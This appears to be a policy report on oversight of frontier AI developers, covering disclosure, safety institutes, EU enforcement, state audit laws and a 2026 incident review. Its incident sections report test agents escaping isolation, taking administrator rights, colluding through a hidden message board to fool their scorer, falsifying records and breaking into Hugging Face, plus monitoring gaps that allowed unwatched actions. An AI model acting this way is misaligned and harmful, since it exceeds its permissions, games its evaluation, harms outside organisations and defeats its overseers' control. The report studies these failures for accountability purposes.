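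A company can use legitimate reasons for withholding information to hide a failure, and outsiders can't tell when it is doing so. OpenAI's framework lets the company delay publication because of security and legal obligations. SB 53 lets developers redact material to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security. The developer must describe what kind of material it removed and why, as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

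One test of whether a company should withhold a fact is what an attacker could do with it. Publishing the wording that defeats a monitor would be dangerous. Publishing how often the monitor failed last month, when staff discovered an incident, or whether an outside tester asked for more time would mostly embarrass the company. Some facts are dangerous only for a while, and software security has a custom for handling them. Researchers who find a flaw commonly give the maker about 90 days to fix it before they publish. Under a similar rule, an AI company could keep a fact secret for a time but would eventually have to explain why.

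Companies also withhold cases because they consider them unimportant. OpenAI's reason for not disclosing the wiki episode was that it was not a security incident and resembled behavior it had already reported. That may have been an honest judgment, but repeated behavior is informative because it suggests that the earlier fix didn't work.

### Why transparency alone is not enough

Brundage and colleagues argue that public disclosure cannot give people good reason to trust frontier AI companies, even when those companies are willing to disclose. Many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential, and most readers lack the expertise to interpret them. The companies are also reporting on themselves, which has worked badly in other industries. Public information rarely includes the exact conditions of a test, whether its result would hold in other settings, or whether someone softened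 or left out a bad finding.

Their last point is the strongest. If OpenAI had published all 20 of its research problems and every attempt the model made, experts could have checked the grading, but they still wouldn't have known whether OpenAI had run another test with a worse result and left it out. Only someone with access to the company's records, such as an auditor, could find that out.

Audits don't justify less disclosure, though, because the public also has to judge the auditors and can only do so from what the auditors publish. Companies could also disclose much more without helping attackers, including how often people use a model for risky tasks, how much its training data overlaps with its tests, and how many incidents they have found but not yet reported.

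## What governments can test, demand and punish

An AI company can refuse to show an auditor its records. It can also turn away most of the government bodies that test AI, because they have no legal right to examine a model either. A public body's powers can range from asking a company for access, to testing its models and requiring information, to fining it, suing it or blocking a model. The institutes that governments founded specifically for AI safety have the weakest of these powers.

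| Authority | Start | Strongest powers over a developer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| UK AI Security Institute | November 2023 | Ask for a model and test it if the company agrees; no penalties |
| US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (since renamed) | Announced in November 2023 | Ask for a model and test it if the company agrees; no penalties |
| European AI Office | Enforcement since August 2, 2026 | Require information, evaluate models, restrict access to the EU market, and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher |
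| California's Office of Emergency Services and attorney general | SB 53 in force since January 2026 | Receive incident reports (the Office) and sue for up to $1 million per violation (the attorney general) |
| New York's attorney general and a new office in the state's financial regulator | RAISE Act in force from January 1, 2027 | Require safety frameworks and incident reports, and sue for up to $1 million, or $3 million for a repeat violation |
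| Illinois, under SB 315 | Audits from 2028 | Require an outside audit every year |

The European fines are much larger than the American ones. Under the rule described in Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), a company with €50 billion in annual turnover could owe up to €1.5 billion. Suppose this company would lose €100 million by delaying a model until its safeguards were ready. A single $1 million fine would not change its decision even if it were certain to be caught, but the European maximum would if the company thought it had more than a one in 15 chance of paying it.

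### How a safety institute tests a model

Governments know things about weapons and foreign hackers that they can't share with a nonprofit. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* gives this as a reason for having a public evaluator, since someone has to compare a model's answers with secret knowledge. The UK AI Security Institute also advertises priority access to more than £1.5 billion of public computing. Opinio Juris' *The UK's Contribution to Developing the International Governance of AI Safety* (2025) describes the UK institute as the only one with ample resources among those that eight countries had set up by late 2025.

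The institute gets a model by agreement with the developer, often before release. It tests what the model can do in areas such as hacking, biology and chemistry, and tries to get past its safeguards. It then gives the developer its results and may publish some of them.

In April 2026, for example, the institute published its tests of Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model with unusually strong hacking skills. In one test, the model had to complete 32 steps to take over a simulated company network, a task the institute estimated would take a human about 20 hours. Mythos Preview completed the attack in 3 of 10 attempts and got through 22 steps on average. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

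Ten attempts are too few to measure a success rate precisely. With 3 successes in 10, the 95% confidence interval is about 7% to 65%. But even at 7%, an attacker who could make 50 independent attempts would have a 97% chance of succeeding at least once (1 − 0.93^50). The simulation was also easier than many real networks because nobody was defending it, so the result applies more to poorly protected companies than to well-guarded ones.

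Anthropic had already limited the model to selected organizations before the institute published. If Anthropic had released the model to everyone, the institute could have objected and published its findings but not stopped the release. This limit on the institute's power was part of the plan from the start. techUK (2024), a trade association, explained that the institute's results would inform companies' decisions, not serve as a "red or green light" for release.

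### Criticism of voluntary access

When the UK institute was six months old, the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research organization, thought this arrangement was inadequate. Its *Safety first?* (2024) cited reports that three of the four major developers had failed to provide promised pre-release access to their latest models. Evaluators who did get access could usually only prompt the model, without seeing its training data. A company could also give the UK institute one version of a model and later sell another that behaved differently.

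The Ada Lovelace Institute wanted laws to make companies provide models, data and documents, and to let the UK institute and other regulators block unsafe releases. It compared the existing system to one in which drug companies set the standards for testing their own drugs and no regulator could refuse approval. It warned that effective regulation would be expensive, since established safety regulators typically cost more than £100 million a year.

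Access has improved since 2024, as the Mythos tests show, but companies can still withdraw it. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK's Legislative Strategy for AI Right* opposes making the UK institute a regulator, because this could damage its reputation as a trusted and independent technical body. Companies may well also be more open with scientists who can't fine them.

These positions can largely be reconciled if one body investigates and another enforces. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigates plane crashes and can demand evidence, but it can't ground an aircraft or fine an airline, which is the aviation regulator's job. Britain could similarly give its institute a legal right to examine models and leave decisions about releases to another body. The institute would lose some goodwill, but a company with an alarming model could no longer refuse the test.

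The American center is in a weaker position than the British one. Congress has never formally authorized it, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan ‘Great American AI Act’ draft proposes new federal AI governance framework*. A draft House bill from June 2026 would do so and allow it $100 million a year for three years. Two days earlier, the White House had issued an executive order asking companies for early access to their models, but an administration can reverse such an order as quickly as it issued it.

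Both bodies changed their remits when they changed their names in 2025. *Liberal Democracies Are Retreating From AI Safety* (Kraus, 2025) points out that the British institute, which had promised in 2023 to study bias and misinformation, announced that it would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech". The American center took on the task of guarding against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation of American technologies by foreign governments". The American change seems more troubling. A laboratory that stops studying bias can still do excellent work on cyberattacks, but a testing body that also defends an industry from regulation has a reason to play down findings that would support regulating it.

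### European enforcement since August 2026

Since August 2, 2026, the European AI Office has been able to require providers of general-purpose AI to answer its questions, and it first used this power later that month. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets of requests. In the first, the Office asked about security, outside evaluations and the monitoring of models already on the market. It sent the second to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

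A company that gives the AI Office incorrect, incomplete or misleading answers risks a fine. If the answers are not enough, the Office can evaluate the model itself and then order corrections. The European Commission, which includes the Office, can also restrict a model's access to the market (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*).

The Commission has so far stayed near the bottom of this ladder. In October its vice-president for technology, Henna Virkkunen, confirmed to dpa that it had questioned companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms (*KI-Angriffe*, 2026). On November 6 it sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their agents' attacks on outside systems, asking how many incidents there had been and which ones had affected Europe. According to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026),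 Virkkunen told reporters that companies had reported incidents but that the Commission still had no overall picture and had learned of some cases from the press. She said formal investigations were possible.

That is a poor result for compulsory reporting, though the companies did not hide everything. In July, Commission officials said both companies had told them about the first incidents before announcing them publicly, according to The Indian Express' *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*. Virkkunen also thought that companies sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing, and a legal duty to report doesn't help with incidents a company hasn't noticed.

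Europe may also have trouble applying its law to these cases. The AI Act largely exempts research, testing and development before a model goes on the market, and the OpenAI models that attacked Hugging Face were experimental. The Commission can argue that the attack reveals weak security at a company that sells other models in Europe. OpenAI could reply that the models involved were not on sale there, and no court has ruled on such arguments.

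In a November letter, summarized in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), a group of organizations and researchers urged European leaders to use the full range of powers, up to fines and removal from the market. They also asked the EU to build the capacity to verify what companies claim about their computing use and test results. This second request may be more important, because the strictest duties under the Act rest on companies' own declarations, and a large fine does not deter a false declaration that nobody can check.

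Fining American companies is also politically risky. When the European Commission announced a fine of €890 million for Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and threatened retaliation, according to Soares (2026), in *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators*. The Commission went ahead with the fine anyway, so the threat doesn't make enforcement impossible, but it gives European governments a reason to prefer asking companies more questions over fining them.

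### American laws on outside auditing

American states have focused on outside auditors. On September 9, 2026, Governor Gavin Newsom of California signed two laws about who may audit AI. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* explains how they fit together.

Under AB 1405, from January 2029, nobody in California may sell or conduct an audit of whether an AI system's controls comply with state law without registering first. Registered auditors must keep their reports for at least ten years. They can't take on an audit if a financial, business or other interest would reasonably be expected to impair their objectivity, and they can't review their own earlier work. They also can't assign anyone who was responsible for the audited matter at the company within the past 12 months.

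SB 813 adds a voluntary higher tier for auditors, the independent verification organization (IVO), which is a private body that a government licenses to check AI companies against safety criteria. An auditor who wants this status in California will have to meet criteria that the state must publish by May 1, 2027. Newsom set that deadline in an executive order he signed on September 18 to speed up both laws, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight*.

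Neither law requires AI companies to have an audit, but they may want one because it can help limit their liability if their AI causes harm. A careless company could try to get the same protection as a careful one by buying a superficial audit, so how well the laws work will depend on how strictly California applies the rules on independence. Those rules cover only audits of compliance with state law, so an evaluation that a company commissions for other purposes may fall outside them.

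Illinois has gone further with SB 315, which requires annual audits from 2028. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, is closer to California's SB 53 and relies mainly on published frameworks and incident reports. The Illinois and California laws could complement each other, since Illinois will create demand for audits and California will have started licensing auditors by 2028, but Illinois doesn't have to accept Californian licenses.

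Congress is considering a national version, the Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting (FRONTIER) Act. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the bill on July 23 with support from both parties. It would set duties according to the size of the developer. These duties include risk frameworks, incident reports and independent audits, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

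It grew out of the draft House bill of June, which would have required developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to be audited twice a year, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported. The American testing center would have certified the auditors. But the draft would have barred states for three years from regulating how companies build AI models. Unions, consumer groups and a commission of House Democrats quickly rejected the draft.

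The objection is strongest if the federal law is weaker than the state laws it replaces. If a three-year bar began in early 2027, it would last into 2030, and Illinois might never carry out an audit under its own law. But two federal audits a year would be more than Illinois requires, and they would cover large developers wherever they were based. A good compromise would be to suspend each state rule only once the federal rule replacing it is in force.

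Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing in November and possibly a vote in December (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). If Congress does not pass the bill before its term ends in early January 2027, the sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

### Licensing the verifiers

Licensed auditors who compete for clients have a reason to be lenient. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists, a think tank, compares this to bond ratings before the 2008 financial crisis, when bond sellers could take their business to whichever agency offered the rating they wanted. Evaluators have already told Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who wrote AB 1405, that they watch what they say to avoid losing access to AI companies, according to Jefferson Public Radio's *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure*.

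Supporters of licensing think competition can help instead. Fathom (2026), a nonprofit that promotes the IVO model, argues that nobody can write a detailed rulebook that keeps up with AI. It prefers the FRONTIER Act, which would set one public standard, the adequate mitigation of catastrophic risk, and let competing verifiers develop better ways to check compliance. The government could revoke a verifier's license if its work proved inadequate in practice.

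This works well when the effects of poor work appear quickly. If a restaurant inspector is too lenient, customers get sick within days. But catastrophes are rare, so a lenient verifier could keep a clean record for a long time. Suppose a strict verifier's clients each have a 1% chance of a catastrophe per year, and a lenient verifier's clients each have a 3% chance. If the lenient verifier has four clients for five years, there is a 54% chance (0.97^20) that none of them has a catastrophe. The government would then have no disaster to hold against the verifier, even though its clients were three times as likely to have one as the strict verifier's.

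A licensing authority therefore can't wait for disasters. It would have to recheck verifiers' work, as technicians did in the Gujarat pollution trial. It could also watch for companies that change verifiers soon after a critical report. Fathom itself wants the government to have more ways to make companies close gaps before a catastrophe is imminent.

Licensing creates another risk if the law is vague about how good an audit must be. Matt O'Shaughnessy of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, warns that organizations tend to do the minimum when they commission an assessment just to satisfy a legal requirement. Bauer-Kahan has the opposite worry, that voluntary tests may be for show, and she thinks strong legal requirements can prevent this. Both worries are plausible, and New York City has required AI audits for long enough to offer some evidence.

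### New York City's compulsory audits

Local Law 144 covers software that employers use to screen or rank people for jobs and promotions in New York City. The city began enforcing it in July 2023. Employers must get an independent bias audit of the software at least once a year, post a summary of the audit on their website and tell candidates that they use the software.

The audit compares how often the software selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups. If it selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. Local Law 144 requires the employer to publish this ratio but sets no minimum, so an employer with a very low ratio can comply and keep using the software, although other laws against discrimination still apply.

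In *Null Compliance* (2024), Lucas Wright and colleagues tested compliance by having 155 student investigators search the websites of 391 employers as a job applicant might. The students found 13 of the required notices to candidates and 18 audit reports, so fewer than 5% of the employers had posted an audit.

The other 95% did not necessarily break the law. Some of them probably used no such software. The law also applies only when a tool substantially assists or replaces human judgment, and employers decide for themselves whether theirs does. An employer can conclude that a manager always makes the final decision and post nothing. Outsiders can't tell whether an employer that posts nothing is breaking the law, which is why Wright and colleagues call these cases "null compliance" rather than violations.

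The New York state comptroller examined the city's enforcement in an audit published in December 2025. The responsible city department had received only two complaints in two years. When the comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, operators misdirected 75% of the calls. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one problem, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 possible violations at the same companies.

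A first violation costs up to $500 and later ones up to $1,500, and each day of unlawful use counts separately, so a full year could cost an employer about $546,500. The size of the fines was therefore not the main weakness, but even large fines have little effect if employers are very unlikely to pay them. Posting an unflattering audit, by contrast, could immediately attract a discrimination lawsuit, so a cautious employer might well have decided it was safer to post nothing.

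Frontier AI should be easier to police in some ways, because a regulator can track a dozen developers more easily than thousands of employers, and a revenue threshold leaves companies less room to decide that the law doesn't apply to them. But waiting for complaints, the department's main failing, would be worse in frontier AI, because people at risk from an unreleased model usually don't know it exists, whereas a rejected job applicant at least knows about the rejection. Illinois's audits could also be punctual and accurate but change nothing if its law doesn't make companies act on bad results.

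### What Newsom's experts recommended

On November 18, 2026, Newsom published recommendations from four experts whom he had asked to review California's AI safety laws. Several of their ideas would address weaknesses in the laws he had signed two months earlier. CalMatters' *Newsom touts an AI kill switch to halt dangerous OpenAI, Anthropic releases* and Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describe the main ones:

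| Subject | Law in November 2026 | Recommendation |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outside audits | Voluntary | Compulsory testing and verification during training, development and deployment |
| Choice of auditor | The company chooses | Consider having state officials assign auditors |
| Standards | Mostly the company's own framework | The state sets minimum standards |
| Reporting a critical incident | Normally within 15 days | Within 48 hours, with more kinds of incident covered |
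| Whistleblowers | Protection for certain employees | Protection for contractors and former employees too |
| Emergencies | No state power to order a shutdown | Companies must show they can shut models down, and the state can order them to |
| AI that develops AI | No limit | The state can cap it, and companies disclose how much computing they use for it |

Having the state assign auditors would do the most to prevent companies from picking lenient ones. The Gujarat trial supports this, although assignment was only one of several changes it made. Newsom's experts ask California only to consider assignment, and the state would first have to license enough qualified auditors to choose from.

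The shutdown power, which would apply when a company refused to contain a dangerous system, attracted the most attention. It is sensible to have in reserve, but refusal has not been the main problem so far. OpenAI says it learned of the attack on Hugging Face from Hugging Face days later, and a state official could hardly have ordered a shutdown before then. A shutdown order would also do nothing about a stolen copy of a model. Requiring companies to prove that they can detect and stop their own agents would probably prevent more harm.

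These are still proposals. Legislators could introduce bills from December 7, and Governor-elect Xavier Becerra promised to move quickly on incident reporting and shutdown powers. Companies may resist, as several did in 2024 when the legislature passed SB 1047. That bill would have required outside audits and a way to shut models down, but Newsom vetoed it, as CalMatters' *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) recounts. The new recommendations cover only catastrophic risk, not discrimination, job losses or harm to children, though the experts argue that a system of qualified auditors would make it easier to examine these later.

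### California's lawsuit against OpenAI

A state can also use laws much older than AI. On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Rob Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company it controls, over the Hugging Face attack and similar incidents. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* makes two claims.

The first is that OpenAI broke the state's Unfair Competition Law. Bonta alleges that it misled the public about how safely it developed and tested its models, and allowed its agents to enter other people's systems without permission. According to the complaint, OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their usual safeguards for experiments and, in the weeks before the attack, ignored or missed signs that agents had escaped.

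The second claim is that OpenAI's testing is a public nuisance, a legal term for something that harms or endangers a considerable number of people. Classic examples are polluted rivers and blocked roads. California argues that the danger to everyone with an internet connection outweighs any social value of unsafe testing.

Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation by answering his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. According to the complaint, OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* notes that the company reported these cases itself and that they are not 80 confirmed cyberattacks.

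OpenAI replies that the suit singles it out for a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. Its spokesman, Drew Pusateri, told the Associated Press that the company had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and dealt constructively with Bonta's office (*California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026). Anthropic's models have also broken into outside systems. This could help OpenAI argue that it met the industry's normal standard, but it doesn't answer the claim that its own public statements were misleading.

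California wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits it made from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If the court counted 80 violations by each of two defendants, the total would be only $400,000. But courts can count violations much more broadly under this law. In an earlier case about pelvic implants, California won about $302 million from Johnson & Johnson because the courts counted misleading communications one by one. An order to change how OpenAI tests its models could matter more than a penalty of either size.

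No court has ruled on these claims, and the complaint gives only Bonta's side. He will have to prove that OpenAI's statements were misleading and that the danger to the public was substantial. The nuisance claim may be harder to win, because most of the people the testing may have endangered suffered no damage. It could also take years. Californian local governments sued lead paint makers for nuisance in 2000, and the companies settled for $305 million in 2019. OpenAI may have to hand over internal records much sooner, because each side in a civil case can demand relevant documents from the other before trial.

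## How the institutions performed in the incidents of 2026

The attack behind California's lawsuit is also the best test so far of the whole oversight system. It involved a company's safety staff, outside evaluators, several governments, and a victim with a security team. Enough of the record is public to work out who knew what and when.

### The July attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, which tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws in software. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI switched off safeguards that its public products have and relied on isolating the agents from the internet and from one another. Most of the agents in the attack ran on a research model that OpenAI did not plan to release.

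Some of the tasks in the test were impossible. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks had never been solved by any of its models. These made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident. When agents couldn't finish a task honestly, they looked for ways to cheat, which eventually led them to Hugging Face.

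OpenAI gives most of the following dates in its technical report:

- In late May, an OpenAI team noticed an agent exchanging messages with others and cases of agents reaching the internet without permission.
- On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents misusing an internal software service during ExploitGym. The on-call staff advised that the test could continue.
- On July 5, after the agents had crashed that service, staff found that they had gained administrator rights over it. OpenAI took it offline, made repairs and resumed testing on July 7.
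- On July 8, agents reached the internet again.
- From July 11 to 13, they broke into Hugging Face, where they ran code on 41 servers and downloaded four private code repositories.
- On July 16, Hugging Face announced the attack without knowing who was responsible. It had already told law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.
- On July 17, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
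- On July 19, another alert inside OpenAI's network started a new investigation. The next day OpenAI found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files, and the two companies realized that they were probably investigating the same attack.
- On July 21, OpenAI (2026) announced that its models were involved.

Hugging Face noticed the attack first, although OpenAI was the first to see its agents misbehave. The California Attorney General writes that OpenAI claims it learned it had lost control only after Hugging Face informed it. OpenAI's report instead starts from its own alert of July 19. By either account, OpenAI did not connect its agents with the attack until a week after the attack ended.

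OpenAI had three earlier chances to prevent it, in late May, on June 27 and on July 5. The staff who responded in June worked out that agents were using the internal service to pass messages, but the leaders who handled the July incident did not know this. They fixed the flaw the agents had used, and the agents found another within about a day after testing resumed. The failure lay in how OpenAI's staff passed on warnings, so no test of a model would have revealed it. An auditor who read the June incident records and interviewed the staff involved might have found it.

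OpenAI already had monitors that read its models' reasoning, but it did not run them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitoring would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That may overstate what the monitors could have done at the time, because OpenAI has since improved them using what it learned from the incident. Leaving them off is still hard to defend, because a monitor that only alerts staff would not spoil a test of hacking ability the way a filter that blocks hacking would.

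Safeguards on commercial models also hindered the victim, Hugging Face, when it tried to analyze the attack with AI. The providers' filters could not distinguish its investigators from attackers, according to *OpenAI Models Hack Hugging Face*. Hugging Face instead used an openly available model from the Chinese company Z.ai to reconstruct about 17,600 events. OpenAI has since added Hugging Face to a program that gives defenders wider access to its models.

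### How long the public waited

Anthropic disclosed the first three of its four incidents on July 30, although some dated to April, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). Reuters reported Anthropic's disclosure of the fourth on September 9.

Evaluators can cause incidents as well as detect them. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute discovered on July 28 that GPT-5.6 Sol had used real outside accounts and services during one of the institute's own cybersecurity tests. The model's setup did not work, and there is no evidence that it affected anyone. By the end of August, METR (2026) had found no evidence that agents had hacked third parties during its evaluations, but it had done only an initial scan.

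The table gives the longest possible gap between each event and its disclosure, since some details may have come out earlier than the date shown:

| Incident | Happened | Noticed | Public | Longest gap |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI's agents reach the internet during training | May 26 | Late May | By August 26 | 92 days |
| OpenAI's agents gain administrator rights over an internal service | June 26 | Partly on June 27, fully on July 5 | By August 26 | 61 days |
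| OpenAI's agents break into Hugging Face | July 11–13 | By Hugging Face before its July 16 announcement; by OpenAI on July 20 | Attack on July 16; OpenAI's role on July 21 | 10 days |
| OpenAI's agents take over one of its research clusters | July 19 | July 19 | By August 26 | 38 days |
| Anthropic's models breach three organizations | From April | By July 30 | July 30 | Three to four months |
| An OpenAI model reaches the internet during training | September 20 | About September 20 | By September 25 | 5 days |

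The September case became public much faster than the similar one in May. OpenAI's new reporting process, which began on September 16, may explain part of the improvement, but OpenAI was also under much closer scrutiny by then. It publicly described the May and June events only after Hugging Face discovered the attack that followed them. Without that discovery, the public might have waited much longer to learn about them, as it did with the October 2025 case, which OpenAI published 11 months later.

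The early reports also needed correcting. According to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, OpenAI later added that its agents had made limited use of four accounts on outside services. Dubach argues that a dated correction is not a failure of reporting, because it records what the company knew at each stage. That seems right, and it would be a mistake to punish companies for publishing early and correcting themselves later.

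Outsiders can't calculate these gaps for most of the incidents. OpenAI has told more than 100 organizations about unauthorized activity by its agents, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). Inc. Russia reports that the lawsuit mentions the Wikimedia Foundation, the software library RubyGems and Australian government websites, and that most such cases had not been public before. California also alleges that agents got into foreign government databases containing sensitive health information.

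### METR's investigation

After the July attack, Hugging Face reconstructed what had happened on its own systems. OpenAI did the same on its side, with help from CrowdStrike, a security company that also assisted OpenAI's lawyers. Two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research carried out the independent investigation of the agents' behavior. California opened a formal investigation in September, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks* (2026).

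*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes the investigators' six days at OpenAI, over three visits between July 29 and August 16. They had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged and about 1,300 records of individual agents' actions and reasoning, and they spoke with nine OpenAI researchers. They could not question the research model behind most of the attack, which OpenAI had locked away, or retrieve data themselves from OpenAI's systems. METR accepted about $400,000 of free computing credits for the work.

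OpenAI had originally invited them for two days. On the first two visits they worked with only about 285 of the agents' records, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. After they pointed out the gaps, OpenAI invited them back and supplied nearly all the rest. This is a good sign of OpenAI's cooperation, but it also shows how much a short visit can miss, since they would have seen less than a quarter of the records if they had stopped after two days.

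METR found that roughly 1,200 agents used the unauthorized message board and about 700 of them joined the attack. Within hours of setting up the board, agents had worked out how to produce the correct answers to their tasks. But they assumed in their reasoning that the automated scorer would also check how they got the answers, so they kept looking for a way to fool it. METR concluded that the agents mainly wanted to find out how the scorer worked, whereas press coverage in July, such as Fortune (2026), had described them as searching Hugging Face for answers. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check how agents got their answers, so the attack did not improve their scores.

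If the agents had been looking for answers, OpenAI could have reduced the risk of such incidents by keeping answers off the internet. METR's finding suggests that it also has to remove impossible tasks or train agents to stop when they are given one.

The investigation showed that test runs can also fail to be independent when agents share techniques with each other. The 1,200 agents on the message board were at most about 6% of the tens of thousands OpenAI had launched. But an agent that discovered a technique could pass it to hundreds of others, so the danger was much greater than that percentage suggests.

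The biggest weakness of the investigation was its reliance on AI, though METR could not have done the work in the time available without it. To read all 1,300 records in six days, each of the three investigators would have had to read about 72 a day, and many records were millions of words or word fragments long. They delegated most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, the model behind about 5% of the agents in the attack. These analysis agents overlooked a large amount of data for one chart, invented differences between two sets of records, and described a plainly deceptive act too charitably. METR noticed no deliberate lying by the analysis agents but is not confident that it would have noticed it.

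At least 7% of the records contained entries that agents had falsified as experiments. METR found only small, obvious cases and thinks large-scale tampering was unlikely, but cannot rule it out.

OpenAI and METR also agreed to limit the independent investigation to which models took part, what they did and how they reasoned. METR did not assess OpenAI's safeguards, how OpenAI had handled the warnings, or whether its planned repairs were adequate, and METR had not seen OpenAI's own report before publication. OpenAI could redact any non-public information, though METR says that no important redactions went unmentioned.

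### Pauses, restarts and a second escape

On July 20 OpenAI blocked all runs of ExploitGym. OpenAI said it also suspended other research in which its frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access. It reported shutting down the whole family of research models by July 23 but found another version still running, which it stopped on July 29. Even a company trying hard to stop a system may need days to find every copy.

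On August 18 OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's new security controls would add about 20% to the computing needed for parts of training, and outside experts estimated that the computing used to investigate the attack had cost $4 million to $15 million. OpenAI restarted its largest planned training run on August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Three days later, Anthropic described its response in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), which included halting external cybersecurity evaluations and pausing its riskier training environments for several weeks.

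In its August technical report, OpenAI warned that agents might find and abuse a single misconfiguration in an otherwise secure system. Twenty-five days later, on September 20, one of its research models did almost exactly that and gained limited internet access. OpenAI contained the incident and paused training, testing and other use of software tools by its most capable models. The pause lasted 11 days, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* (2026).

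Later that month OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. In internal tests the model had not reliably stayed within what it was authorized to do, Reuters reported on September 28, citing *The Wall Street Journal*. This is some of the best evidence that internal safety testing can affect what a company does, because OpenAI gave up a planned product before the public had used it. But holding back a release would not have prevented the incidents of July and September, which both happened inside OpenAI and mostly involved research models.

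During the September pause, OpenAI had teams of its own agents try to break out of their test environments. The agents found previously unknown flaws, and OpenAI fixed them and resumed training on October 1 without internet access. On October 22, METR and Redwood reported the flaws they had found in a pilot review of OpenAI's monitoring, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions without monitoring. They had not verified the fixes. OpenAI announced the restart the next day, when it also disclosed a flaw in Brotli, a widely used program for compressing data.

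In November, California filed its lawsuit and OpenAI reached agreements with four outside evaluators. Inc. Russia also reported a delay to OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, but OpenAI has not confirmed that the delay is connected to the incidents.

### Scores against the standard for managed risk

The incidents tested some of the six conditions for a managed risk more directly than others:

| Task | Condition it tests | Score | Main reason |
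| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Detection | Watched | Poor in July, better in September | Hugging Face discovered the July attack; OpenAI caught the September escape itself |
| Disclosure | Checked independently | Mixed | OpenAI admitted its role within a day of finding the link, but took much longer to describe earlier warnings |
| Investigation | Checked independently | Good on the agents, poor on the company | METR saw nearly all the agents' records but did not assess OpenAI's response |
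| Correction | Reduced to an accepted level | Unproven | OpenAI made major changes, but another escape followed and outsiders have not verified some of the fixes |
| Prevention | Acted on before harm | Failed in July | Three warnings did not lead OpenAI to stop the agents before they broke into Hugging Face |

On a favorable reading, the system worked after a bad start. Known harm from the July attack was limited. Hugging Face found no sign that the agents had altered public models or datasets, and OpenAI reports no effect on its customers' data. Both companies investigated while the evidence was fresh, OpenAI let outsiders read the agents' reasoning, and OpenAI and Anthropic stopped valuable work. The shelved release and the quicker response in September suggest that OpenAI learned something.

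Some of OpenAI's new rules address the specific failures of June and July. For the most severe alerts, staff are now expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. If OpenAI had applied this rule to the genuine alert of June 27, it would have stopped the test two weeks before the attack. OpenAI also now requires monitoring of models' reasoning during training and tests in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol use tools.

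The harm was limited partly because of the agents' goals. A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that the agent was not trying to break things. But it had gained administrator control over parts of the company's systems, including the ability to change private source code. A criminal with the same access could have done far more damage, so the limited harm is weak evidence that the safeguards were adequate.

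The unfavorable reading starts with the warnings that came before the incident. METR published a report on the risk of small rogue deployments on May 19, a week before OpenAI's agents reached the internet without permission. The report identified the general risk, though it could not have identified which server OpenAI needed to repair. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) treats the more specific internal warnings as the main lesson of OpenAI's report. OpenAI concedes that some of those warnings should have led to an earlier response.

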